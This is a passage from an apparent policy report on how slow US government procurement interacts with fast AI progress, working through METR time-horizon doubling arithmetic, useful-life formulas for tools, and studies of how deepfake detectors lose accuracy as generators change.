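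A team that builds a detector with grant funding can publish its code and weights, which removes some of the problems with access and lets agencies copy the detector for free. Keeping it current can still cost a lot, because an agency needs someone to collect new data, run the training and take responsibility for security. The agency may also need permission to reuse the original videos, or may find that the team never recorded how it labeled them.

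### What the Pentagon's software rules cover

The Defense Department already has a procedure for software that needs regular changes, the Software Acquisition Pathway. Programs plan their work, then build and release the software in repeated cycles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether this pathway also includes guidance for program offices on AI.

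Lugo and Davis devised two imaginary programs. One uses AI to combine images, radar and signals intelligence and recommend targets to a human operator. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase and compared the official guidance with what each program would need. They rated the guidance as explicit if it gave direct instructions, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was nothing useful. Since both programs follow the same pathway, gaps that affect only the targeting system probably come from its use of AI.

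| Concern | Rating for the AI system | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific tests appear only in supplementary guidance |
| Data and rights | Partial | No minimum content on data origins, labels or versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or reauthorization |
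| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review before development |

The pathway covers much of what an AI program needs, including frequent releases, version control, cybersecurity and long-term support. Its guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the AI system, the guidance on testing got the best rating, but only because Lugo and Davis counted supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI office. The core testing instructions give less detail on how to set a passing standard for a system whose outputs vary, or how to establish the conditions in which it works. An office that doesn't know about the supplementary guidance could approve a model after tests that suit only ordinary software.

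None of the documents specifies how far a model's performance can fall before a program must retrain it, or clearly sets out when a retrained model needs another authorization. OMB's 2025 memorandum supports contract terms for continued testing, for returning to an earlier version and for standards that a new version must meet before use. An office can write its own thresholds, but only if someone there knows to ask for them. Without a link between releases, data and models, staff may later be unable to tell why a new version does worse or to restore the exact version that worked.

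The study examined documents rather than real programs, and its analysis stops before development begins. One of the two authors, who has worked in defense acquisition, assigned all the ratings. Lugo and Davis also say their findings may apply less to simpler products, such as office chatbots. The study is good evidence that the written rules leave important decisions to each office, but it can't show how many offices decide badly.

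### Which obstacles an agency can remove

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists fixed budget cycles, procurement cycles and civil-service rules among the constraints on public bodies. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test how much delay each constraint causes. In the US cases, almost every obstacle comes partly from law, but agencies have made many of them worse through their own policies and habits.

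| Obstacle | What the law sets | What the agency decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Competition for work outside the contract's scope | Whether the first contract requires later tests and retraining |
| Money | The purposes and time limits of appropriations | Whether its budget request includes retraining and running costs |
| Data and models | Ownership rights and the basic licensing rules | Which rights it tries to buy before signing |
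| Security review | Protection of federal systems, with a government official accepting the risk | Its paperwork, and much of what it reviews again |
| Grants | When to use a grant or a contract | Whether it plans to pay for maintenance after the research |
| Staff | Hiring rules and the money available | Which posts it creates and fills, and who checks each tool |

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their systems under standards that NIST develops. NIST offers more than 1,000 possible security controls and expects organizations to choose those that fit. No statute requires each office to create its own forms, yet CSET reports that the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials with differing security review processes and paperwork. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department was already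 overhauling its authorization process to rely more on continuous monitoring, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

The vacancies in the Responsible AI Division also look more like a management choice than a legal limit, since the department authorized the posts in 2023 and officials attributed the lack of hiring to the department's own restructuring. Similarly, GAO found that none of the four agencies whose AI policies it checked required staff to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases. All four agreed to change this. OMB rules are a mixed case, because the White House can revise them without Congress but an individual agency can't.

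An agency may still struggle to change its habits even when it is free to. Continuous security monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but CSET reports that programs still rarely achieve it. This is partly because an authorizing official can be blamed for a breach but doesn't have to answer for damage from a delayed update.

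## How much AI changes during a purchase, worked out in numbers

The harm from a two-year delay depends on how much AI changes in that time. The best-known measure of this change is the length of the software tasks that the best models can handle, tracked by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. At the pace of late 2026, that length grows about 100 times in two years. This helps predict how long an evaluation suite will last, but it is of little use for a video detector. For a detector, an agency has to measure the useful life directly and then compare it with the delivery lag and the time between updates.

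### Doubling times

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia was a one-minute task. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, was a 56-minute task. Making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster was an eight-hour task. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then had 13 AI models attempt them.

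For each model, they fitted a curve that shows how the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The numbers α and β describe the model. The left side is zero at a 50% chance of success, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). In March 2025 the horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024.

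The doubling time is now about half as long. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The number of doublings during a delay is the delay divided by the doubling time. A 24-month delay contains 24 / 3.6, or about 6.7 doublings, which is a factor of about 100 (2 to the power of 6.7). At the old rate, the same delay would have contained 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 11. The table also includes the delivery lags estimated earlier, which are 12 months for an order on an existing contract, 14 for a new contract and 23 for a grant followed by a contract.

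| Delay in months | Doublings, one every 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon | Doublings, one every 7 months | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3 times | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 3.3 | 10 times | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 14 | 3.9 | 15 times | 2.0 | 4 times |
| 23 | 6.4 | 84 times | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 | 6.7 | 102 times | 3.4 | 11 times |

AI now advances about as much in 12 months as it did in 24 months at the old rate. An agency that had halved its delivery lag since early 2025 would therefore still receive tools about as out of date as before.

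A small error in the doubling time changes the larger factors a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if 3.6 months is off by 10%, the factor for a 24-month delay could be anywhere from 67 to 170. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias from METR having timed more capable people on the harder tasks.

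### What a longer time horizon means for a tool

A model with a horizon 100 times longer isn't 100 times as capable in general. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

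The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. For the November update, it added some tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agency with an out-of-date evaluation suite therefore probably can't just ask a model to write a new one.

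*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), makes a stronger objection. It compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed the same, it wouldn't affect the table above, which depends only on growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, but a good reason not to apply the 3.6-month figure to every kind of work. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, is similarly cautious. The three measures in it that show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers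 automatically and train models on the results.

An agency can't use the time horizon to predict how fast a video detector will fail. Detectors look for traces that generators leave in images or sound, and METR's tasks don't involve those traces. A new generator could defeat a detector within weeks even if the time horizon hadn't changed, and a detector could keep working through six doublings of the time horizon if forgers kept using the same face-swap program. The agency can only find out how long a detector stays useful by testing it on newer fakes.

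The connection is much closer for an evaluation suite of software tasks. If the best model has a one-hour horizon on the suite's freeze date and the hardest tasks take a skilled person eight hours, the horizon has to double three times to reach eight hours, which takes 10.8 months at the current rate. The best model then passes about half of the hardest tasks, so the suite can still measure some improvement. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was about one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. If that still holds, the best model needs another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months, to pass 80% of the hardest tasks. It would reach that level about 19 months after the freeze date, so a suite with a 24-month delivery lag would be close to saturation before officials first ran it.

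Harder tasks don't keep a tool current for much longer, either. Replacing the eight-hour tasks with 16-hour ones adds only 3.6 months, although the developers would need much more time to build them and check that people can do them. METR had this problem with its own suite. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

### Is progress speeding up?

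Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The next month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

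Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

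A slow purchase would still be risky even if progress on an index were steady. In METR's formula, the horizon is 2^(α/β), so if α rises by the same amount every month and β stays fixed, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. DeepMind's index may use a different scale, but a steady rise in it is compatible with the growth in the table.

### Old capabilities get cheaper

An agency also has to consider who can afford the AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on five benchmarks, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

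At 13-fold a year, the price falls 169-fold in two years, so a job that cost $10,000 on a tool's freeze date would cost about $59 when an agency with a 24-month lag first used the tool. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, which would reduce the cost to between $100 and $400. At either rate, many more people could afford the job after two years.

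Much of this drop comes early. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. So if a capability is new on the freeze date, its price falls fastest while the agency is still waiting for the tool.

A tool built for older AI may do poorly even if most people use older capabilities, because the cheap version of a capability often comes from a different model. Luna matched o3's score, but a detector trained only on text from o3 might not recognize text from Luna. These prices are for text models answering questions in mathematics and science or playing games, so an election office can't use them to work out what a convincing fake video costs. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

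### The useful share of a tool's service

Consider a detector that the vendor delivers once and never updates. Counting in months from the freeze date, staff start using it at month L, the delivery lag, and stop at month L + S, where S is the length of service. The detector is good enough until month H, the end of its useful life. If H falls during the service period, staff get H − L useful months out of S, so:

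useful share = (H − L) / S

A negative result means the detector was out of date on arrival, so the share is 0. A result above 1 means the detector was still good enough when staff stopped using it, so the share is 1.

With a useful life of 12 months and a service period of 36 months, a lag of 24 months gives (12 − 24) / 36, which is negative, so the useful share is zero. A lag of six months gives 6 / 36, or one sixth. The next table shows the share for other values, all with a 36-month service period.

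| Delivery lag (L) | H = 12 months | H = 24 months | H = 36 months | H = 60 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 17% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 12 months | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 14 months | 0% | 28% | 61% | 100% |
| 23 months | 0% | 3% | 36% | 100% |

If a detector's useful life is 12 months, an agency that cuts its lag from 23 months to 12 gains nothing. Each month cut below 12 adds one useful month, but even a detector delivered with no lag is out of date for two thirds of the contract. If the useful life is five years, all of these lags are harmless. Whether government buys a tool too slowly therefore depends on the tool's useful life as well as the lag.

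A shorter contract can raise the useful share of the service period without giving staff any more useful months. With a lag of six months and a useful life of 12, cutting the service period from 36 months to 12 raises the useful share from 17% to 50%, but staff still get only six useful months. The agency saves money if it stops paying for the tool sooner, but it then needs another tool.

The formula treats a detector as either good enough or not, but recall may decline gradually. A detector whose recall has dropped from 76% to 74% is hardly worse, even if the agency's minimum is 75%. Using the formula also requires knowing H, which the agency can only estimate until new generators appear.

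### The age of a tool with regular updates

Now suppose the vendor installs an update every R months and needs r months to turn new data into an installed version. As with the police laboratory's detector, each updated version's data are r months old when it goes live and R + r months old when the next version replaces it, however long the contract lasts. The original delivery lag affects only the version staff use before the first update.

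Each update is like a small purchase that takes r months to deliver and stays in service for R months, so the useful share after the first update is (H − r) / R, again limited to between 0 and 1. For the laboratory, where r = 3 and H = 12, yearly updates (R = 12) would keep the detector good enough 75% of the time.

An agency with a 24-month lag could therefore try to buy faster, pay for updates, or do both. With 36 months of service, a 12-month useful life and three months to prepare each update, it would get these results:

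| Delivery lag | Updates | Useful months out of 36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | None | 0 |
| 6 months | None | 6 |
| 24 months | Every 6 months | 30 |
| 6 months | Every 6 months | 36 |

Cutting the lag by 18 months adds six useful months, while updates add 30 even if the first version arrives just as late. With updates, the slow buyer loses only the first six months, and could avoid that loss by requiring the vendor to install an up-to-date version on the first day.

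Faster purchase still reduces the time an agency spends without any tool, a benefit the table leaves out. It is also the most important factor when the service period is short. Suppose an office needs a detector only for a 90-day election campaign, and the detector has the same 12-month useful life. With a six-month lag, it would work for the whole campaign. With a 24-month lag, it would not work at all, and six-monthly updates would not help because the first would arrive after the vote.

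Updates can also fail to help if each one takes too long. If r is 12 months or more, a tool with a 12-month useful life is never current, however often the vendor installs a new version. Below that limit, slower updates mean that the agency needs more of them. When each update takes three months, the agency can wait up to nine months between updates and needs only three during a three-year contract. Adding the seven-month security review from the earlier example cuts the wait to two months, so the agency needs 17 updates. Shortening that review could easily do more good than shortening the original purchase.

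Regular updates also make it less risky to buy early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. An agency faces a small version of this dilemma when it buys a detector before it knows which fakes will become common. If it guesses wrong, updates allow the mistake to be corrected in the next version rather than after the contract ends.

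If AI progress speeds up, the agency may need to update the detector more often than it expects. Suppose new generators arrive twice as fast and the detector's useful life falls from 12 months to six. If each update takes three months to prepare, the longest safe interval between updates falls from nine months to three, so the agency needs updates three times as often.

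## How detectors lose accuracy as generators change

The 12-month useful life in the previous calculations was an assumption. Measured results vary widely. One detector's recall was 99% on the kind of fakes it was trained on but 64% on a collection made about eight months later. In another study, the best detector averaged an AUC of 97% on generators absent from its training data. Accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new fakes resemble those in the training data, and a generator's release date is only a rough guide to that.

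### How a detector learns traces

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on images labeled real or fake. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its patterns, and combines the features into a score. Software then compares the score with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network gives high scores to images with patterns that were common in the training fakes and rare in the real images.

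Some of these patterns come from the way a generator works. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, typically leave grid-like marks in their pictures. Diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, often don't, as Fontana, Diko and colleagues note in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025). A detector that relies on the grid can therefore do very well on GAN images but miss those from a diffusion model. A face-swap program can leave traces around the edge of the new face, but a program that generates the whole picture creates no such edge. Developers also fix known flaws. Early detectors looked for unnatural blinking, which newer generators have largely corrected.

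A detector can learn to separate real training images from fake ones by any difference between them, even an accidental one, without learning what all fakes have in common. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, trained a detector on about 324,000 images in which every real image was a JPEG and every fake was a PNG. It learned to rely on the file format and caught only 1.2% of fakes saved as JPEGs. The detector didn't go out of date, because it would have failed on JPEG fakes as soon as it was finished.

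If a new generator leaves different traces, its images contain few of the patterns the detector looks for, so the detector labels them real. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), which tested five detectors on art from a newer type of diffusion model, warns that this loss of accuracy can grow unnoticed. False alarms don't necessarily increase, so an office may not get the complaints about wrongly flagged videos that would prompt it to check the detector.

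### A test on fakes from eight months later

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute measured this loss of accuracy on videos of faces. They used DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking and gesturing in front of webcams. Its makers released the first version in August 2024 and generated version 2.0 in April 2025. Each version includes about 200 people. The two versions have no people or exact generators in common.

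The detector first used one network to examine the face in up to 50 frames of each video, then a second to look for inconsistencies between frames. The second network improved performance by only a few percentage points. The team trained one detector on version 1.1 and another on version 2.0, then tested each on both versions, using videos of people who weren't in the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | False alarms | AUC |
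| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.1 | Version 1.1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 99.7% |
| Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | 64.2% | 4.2% | 90.2% |
| Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | 97.8% | 24.2% | 94.5% |

The older detector missed more than a third of the newer fakes. The hypothetical police laboratory wanted 75% recall, and by that standard the detector's useful life on this material was less than eight months. Every delivery lag estimated earlier was longer than that, so the detector would fall short of the laboratory's standard for its entire time in service.

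The AUC of 90.2% is much less alarming than the recall. The detector still gave most new fakes higher scores than most real videos, but many of those scores were now below the threshold. A lower threshold might restore enough recall without too many false alarms, but the laboratory would need some recent fakes to find out. (The study also reports that accuracy fell to 69.5%. This figure implies about five fakes for every real video, which doesn't match the test set that the study lists, but recall, false alarms and AUC don't depend on that ratio.)

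Richings and colleagues attribute the drop to six months of progress in deepfakes, although the dates they give are eight months apart. Neither period is a good measure of how fast the generators changed, because several of the supposedly new programs were old. SimSwap, which dates from 2020, made about 8% of the fakes in the version 2.0 test. Together, SimSwap, INSwapper, Diff2Lip and LivePortrait, all public by July 2024, made almost half of the fakes. A developer in August 2024 could have trained a detector on fakes from all four.

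Also, about half of the newer test fakes were avatars, which animate a single photograph and don't appear in version 1.1. When the team plotted the older detector's features, the avatars fell between the real videos and the face swaps. The study doesn't give the older detector's recall for each kind of fake, so the avatars' share of the 35-point drop is unknown. But part of the drop clearly came from the detector's unfamiliarity with avatars rather than from its age.

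The reverse test supports this. The newer detector caught nearly all the older fakes but flagged 24% of the older real videos. No generator made the real videos, so the two versions must differ in other ways, perhaps in the people filmed or the recording conditions.

### Images posted on X from 2023 to 2025

DeepSpeak's makers produced its fakes for research, but in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on images posted on the social network X. They found the images through Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. The test set had 10,866 AI-generated images and about as many real ones posted with misleading captions, with the same number of each for every year.

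The team ran three specialized detectors and three general-purpose AI models without retraining any of them. This is close to the test recommended earlier for telling whether a tool is out of date. All six caught a smaller share of the later fakes. The study gives start and end figures for four of them:

| Tool | Type | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RINE | Detector | 74.7% | 39.3% |
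| B-Free | Detector | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General model | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General model | 61.1% | 45.7% |

RINE's accuracy fell less, from 74.2% to 54.0%, because its false alarm rate was fairly stable. But that rate was high, at about 31% over the whole period. By late 2025, RINE flagged roughly four in ten fakes and three in ten real images, so a flag was very weak evidence that an image was fake. An office with the police laboratory's limit of 10% false alarms could not have used RINE at this threshold even in 2023.

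Some of the labels are wrong. Chrysidis and colleagues labeled the images using keywords from the notes and judgments by Gemma 3, and when they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI-generated labels. These errors would reduce measured recall in every period, but they could explain a 35-point fall only if the labeling got much worse over time. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the older images, which would inflate their early scores.

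### A formula for decay

Fontana and colleagues went further and proposed a formula for the decline. They arranged six datasets of fakes, released between 2018 and 2024, in chronological order and trained small networks on them in turn. At each step, they tested the network on datasets that had not yet come out. They tried 618 combinations of training methods and settings, and average results on future datasets were close to guessing. Their formula gives the AUC on a later generator:

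AUC = 0.5 + T_max × (T_decay)^k

The 0.5 is the AUC of random guessing. T_max is the best AUC that any combination achieved on the next dataset, minus 0.5, which was 0.094. T_decay is the average share of this above-chance performance that remains when the detector is tested on the dataset after that, which was 0.54. The exponent k is the number of steps beyond the next generator, so k = 0 is the next generator itself.

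| k | Generator after the last one in training | Calculation | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First | 0.5 + 0.094 | 59.4% |
| 1 | Second | 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54 | 55.1% |
| 2 | Third | 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54² | 52.7% |
| 3 | Fourth | 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³ | 51.5% |

An agency can't convert these steps into months because the datasets came out at irregular intervals. The first two dated datasets were 27 months apart, while others followed much more closely. The exponential shape is also partly an assumption, since Fontana and colleagues measured the loss over one step and assumed the same proportional loss at each later step.

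The more serious problem is that the best result, an AUC of 59.4% on the very next dataset, was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so performance had little room to fall. The datasets were very different, ranging from low-resolution face-swap videos to whole images from Stable Diffusion, and the networks were small enough to run on phones. The formula describes how such detectors fail when the type of fake changes completely, but it is weak evidence for the paper's general claim that a detector trained once can't work on future generators.

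Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, got far better results with a similar chronological test. They grouped 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 into fours by release date, trained a detector on all the groups up to a given date, and tested it on the next group. Their best detector had an average AUC of 97.4% on the next four generators. It used a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, and its training images were JPEG-compressed up to three times to imitate sharing on social media. With a basic training method and a smaller network, the average was 85.1%.

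These averages can hide a bad failure on one generator, and they end in 2024. Xu and colleagues compared detectors on 24 test sets covering more than 90 generators, including newer ones. B-Free, one of the detectors from the X study, had an average AUC of 95.9% on standard research benchmarks but 67.1% on sets from the latest generators. The average for OmniAID, a 2026 detector, fell only from 94.2% to 90.0%.

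B-Free's training data may be more of a problem than its design. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that B-Free, retrained on a different dataset, reached an average AUC of 88.8% on 14 generators released after December 2024. The two studies used different test images, so the gap between 67.1% and 88.8% only roughly indicates the effect of retraining.

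Xu and colleagues also built a detector, SaySee, without training it on any fakes. It uses a large model trained to match images with text, and measures whether a picture is closer to descriptions such as "an AI-generated image" or to ones such as "a real image". This works because the model seems to have learned to tell real images from generated ones from its enormous training set. SaySee's average AUC was 99.7% on the standard benchmarks and 96.3% on the latest generators.

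Even so, SaySee's recall at a fixed threshold was 96.9% on the benchmarks and 76.5% on the latest generators. An agency that looked only at the AUC would hardly notice that the detector was missing almost a quarter of the newest fakes. When the team chose the threshold using real photographs, including some from social media, recall on those fakes rose to 81.0% and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 3.4%. An agency can make this adjustment without collecting new fakes, so it is worth trying before paying for retraining.

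### Release date or unfamiliarity?

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) hypothesized that detector scores become less trustworthy as generators get newer, but later abandoned the hypothesis. The study tested a detector trained on face swaps against 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. For each generator, Biswas measured the detector's competence, meaning its AUC on that generator's fakes, and its calibration error. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the videos it rates as 90% likely to be fake are fake.

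Calibration error was slightly higher for newer generators, with a correlation of 0.30. After Biswas accounted for competence, the correlation fell to 0.01, so release date had no significant independent effect.

This result is about whether the detector's scores can be taken at face value, not whether it catches fakes. Buyers worry that newer generators will make a detector less competent. If they do, its age still matters, but accounting for competence removes that effect from the calculation. Newer generators were somewhat harder for this detector, but the correlation was only −0.30, which could easily be chance with 21 generators. With another measure of calibration error, the correlation with release date was 0.36 after accounting for competence, which also wasn't statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of date.

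The figures for individual generators are more useful to a buyer. Sorted by kind of fake, they give these averages:

| Kind of fake | Generators | Release years | Average AUC | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face swap | 6 | 2016 to 2023 | 91% | 82% to 95% |
| Reenactment, which changes a face's expression or movements | 6 | 2019 to 2023 | 64% | 43% to 82% |
| Entirely synthetic face | 9 | 2020 to 2024 | 63% | 43% to 77% |

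The detector's performance depended far more on the kind of fake than on the year the program was released. Its AUC was 94% on BlendFace, a face-swap program from 2023, and 47% on Wav2Lip, a lip-sync program from 2020. Biswas classes all six face-swap programs as in-domain for this detector, so its good results on them don't show that it could handle unfamiliar fakes.

Detectors can also be less accurate on people unlike those in their training data. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea assessed 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (CSIRO, 2025). One was trained on celebrity faces and was much worse at spotting fakes of other people. Training it on newer celebrity videos might not have helped.

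A buyer should therefore ask which generators and kinds of fake are in the training data, rather than rely on a recent freeze date. An election office that mostly receives lip-sync videos would gain little from a detector retrained last month only on face swaps. The office should also ask for recall on each kind of fake at the threshold it will use, because a good overall average can hide the 47% cases. After delivery, it can test the detector whenever a new generator becomes popular. If recall holds up, the office doesn't need to buy an update just because the tool is a year old. But if an unfamiliar kind of fake starts to circulate, waiting for the next scheduled update could be a mistake.

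Such tests need labeled fakes, which an office may not have. Biswas found a possible early warning that doesn't require labels. When a detector performs poorly on a generator's fakes, more of its scores tend to be near 50%, which raises a statistic called predictive entropy. On the main detector, this statistic separated the 14 generators with high calibration error from the other seven almost perfectly. The signal was much weaker on a second detector. Biswas also calculated it for batches that each contained fakes from a single generator, whereas an office usually receives a mixture from unknown sources. It could still be a cheap way to decide when to pay for a proper test.

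### What retraining needs

Richings and colleagues trained their older detector on increasing amounts of version 2.0 data to see how much it needed. They did the same with a network that had learned to recognize ordinary objects but had never been trained on deepfakes. The older detector was the better starting point when the new data included only a few dozen people, but the object-recognition network was better with about 100 or more.

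A requirement of a hundred people amounts to roughly 8,000 videos, because each person in DeepSpeak appears in about 80 videos, real and fake. The team chose people at random and didn't test whether a smaller but more diverse group would be enough.

Training on older fakes can make it harder for a detector to learn to spot new ones. With half of the new training data, a detector trained from scratch scored 81.2% on avatars, while one that started from the old detector scored 61.7%. The score combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Richings and colleagues think the older network's features were too specialized to the fakes it had learned from. A contract that pays only for adjustments to an existing model could therefore leave an agency with a worse detector than a contract that lets the vendor start again.

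Collecting the fakes can take longer than training on them. If a generator is public, the vendor can film volunteers and make as many fakes as it needs, but if criminals use a private one, the vendor has to wait for enough of its output to turn up. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) concludes from earlier research that fresh data and a wide range of generators matter, along with the network's design, and that most updating is still manual. The paper evaluates its authors' own system for continual updates, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but the results for B-Free also support it.

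Retraining takes more computing when the vendor reuses more old material. But a network trained only on new fakes tends to get worse at detecting old ones, and people keep using old generators. In Pellegrini and colleagues' tests, one of the smaller networks averaged an AUC of 92.0% on past generators when they retrained it on everything, and 82.1% when they used only the newest group.

In one study, retraining on the new fakes plus a sample of old ones, with fewer from older generators, gave most of the benefit of full retraining. It took 43% as much computing on average, and AUC on the next group of generators was only 0.9 percentage points lower than with full retraining. Fontana and colleagues report updates that took about 155 times less computing than full retraining, but the updated networks were usually less accurate than the fully retrained ones.

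A team also has to decide when to retrain. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) trains its detector again whenever accuracy on newly generated images drops below 90%. The Pentagon's software guidance has no such trigger. A public agency would do better to set separate limits for recall and false alarms, since accuracy can hide a change in either.

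### If the traces disappear

All this assumes that fakes will continue to differ from real videos in ways a detector can learn. Richings and colleagues call this assumption the most significant limitation of their work and think it may well prove false. If a generator's videos matched real ones in every measurable respect, retraining the detector would not help.

Some recent results suggest that fakes may be getting harder to detect as generators change. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models identified an average of 50.4% of face images made with Gemini 3, about the same as random guessing. But these models were not specialized detectors, and the images were high-quality, studio-style portraits, which may contain fewer obvious mistakes than other fakes.

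Specialized detectors still find traces, though the traces seem to be changing and in some cases getting fainter. The Turing team's fairly simple detector had an AUC of 99.8% on the April 2025 fakes after training on them. SaySee scored 96.3% in November 2026 on test sets that included images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, although it missed many of the Nano Banana 2 images in one of those sets.

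The main alternative to detection is provenance, which means recording where a file came from rather than working it out afterwards. A generator can embed a watermark, a hidden signal that software can read later, in everything it produces. Other systems keep a separate record of a file's origin and history. CSIRO recommends fingerprinting techniques that track where deepfakes come from. Richings and colleagues think that watermarks and other provenance records would be the only option left if the traces that detectors rely on vanished.

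Provenance is attractive to a public agency because it doesn't depend on a generator's mistakes. A better generator doesn't make a video's watermark harder to read, so a tool that checks for watermarks could stay useful much longer than a detector. An agency could also attach provenance records to its own videos to help people confirm that an official announcement is real.

Watermarks work only if generators add them, and Richings and colleagues consider near-universal adoption unrealistic. Well-funded attackers can train their own generators without watermarks, and careless developers may add one that is easy to destroy. Attackers can also build software to remove watermarks, or to imitate them, which could make a real video look fake. Richings and colleagues also expect technical obstacles to prevent wide use of records based on blockchains, which are shared databases that are hard to alter,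 in the near future.

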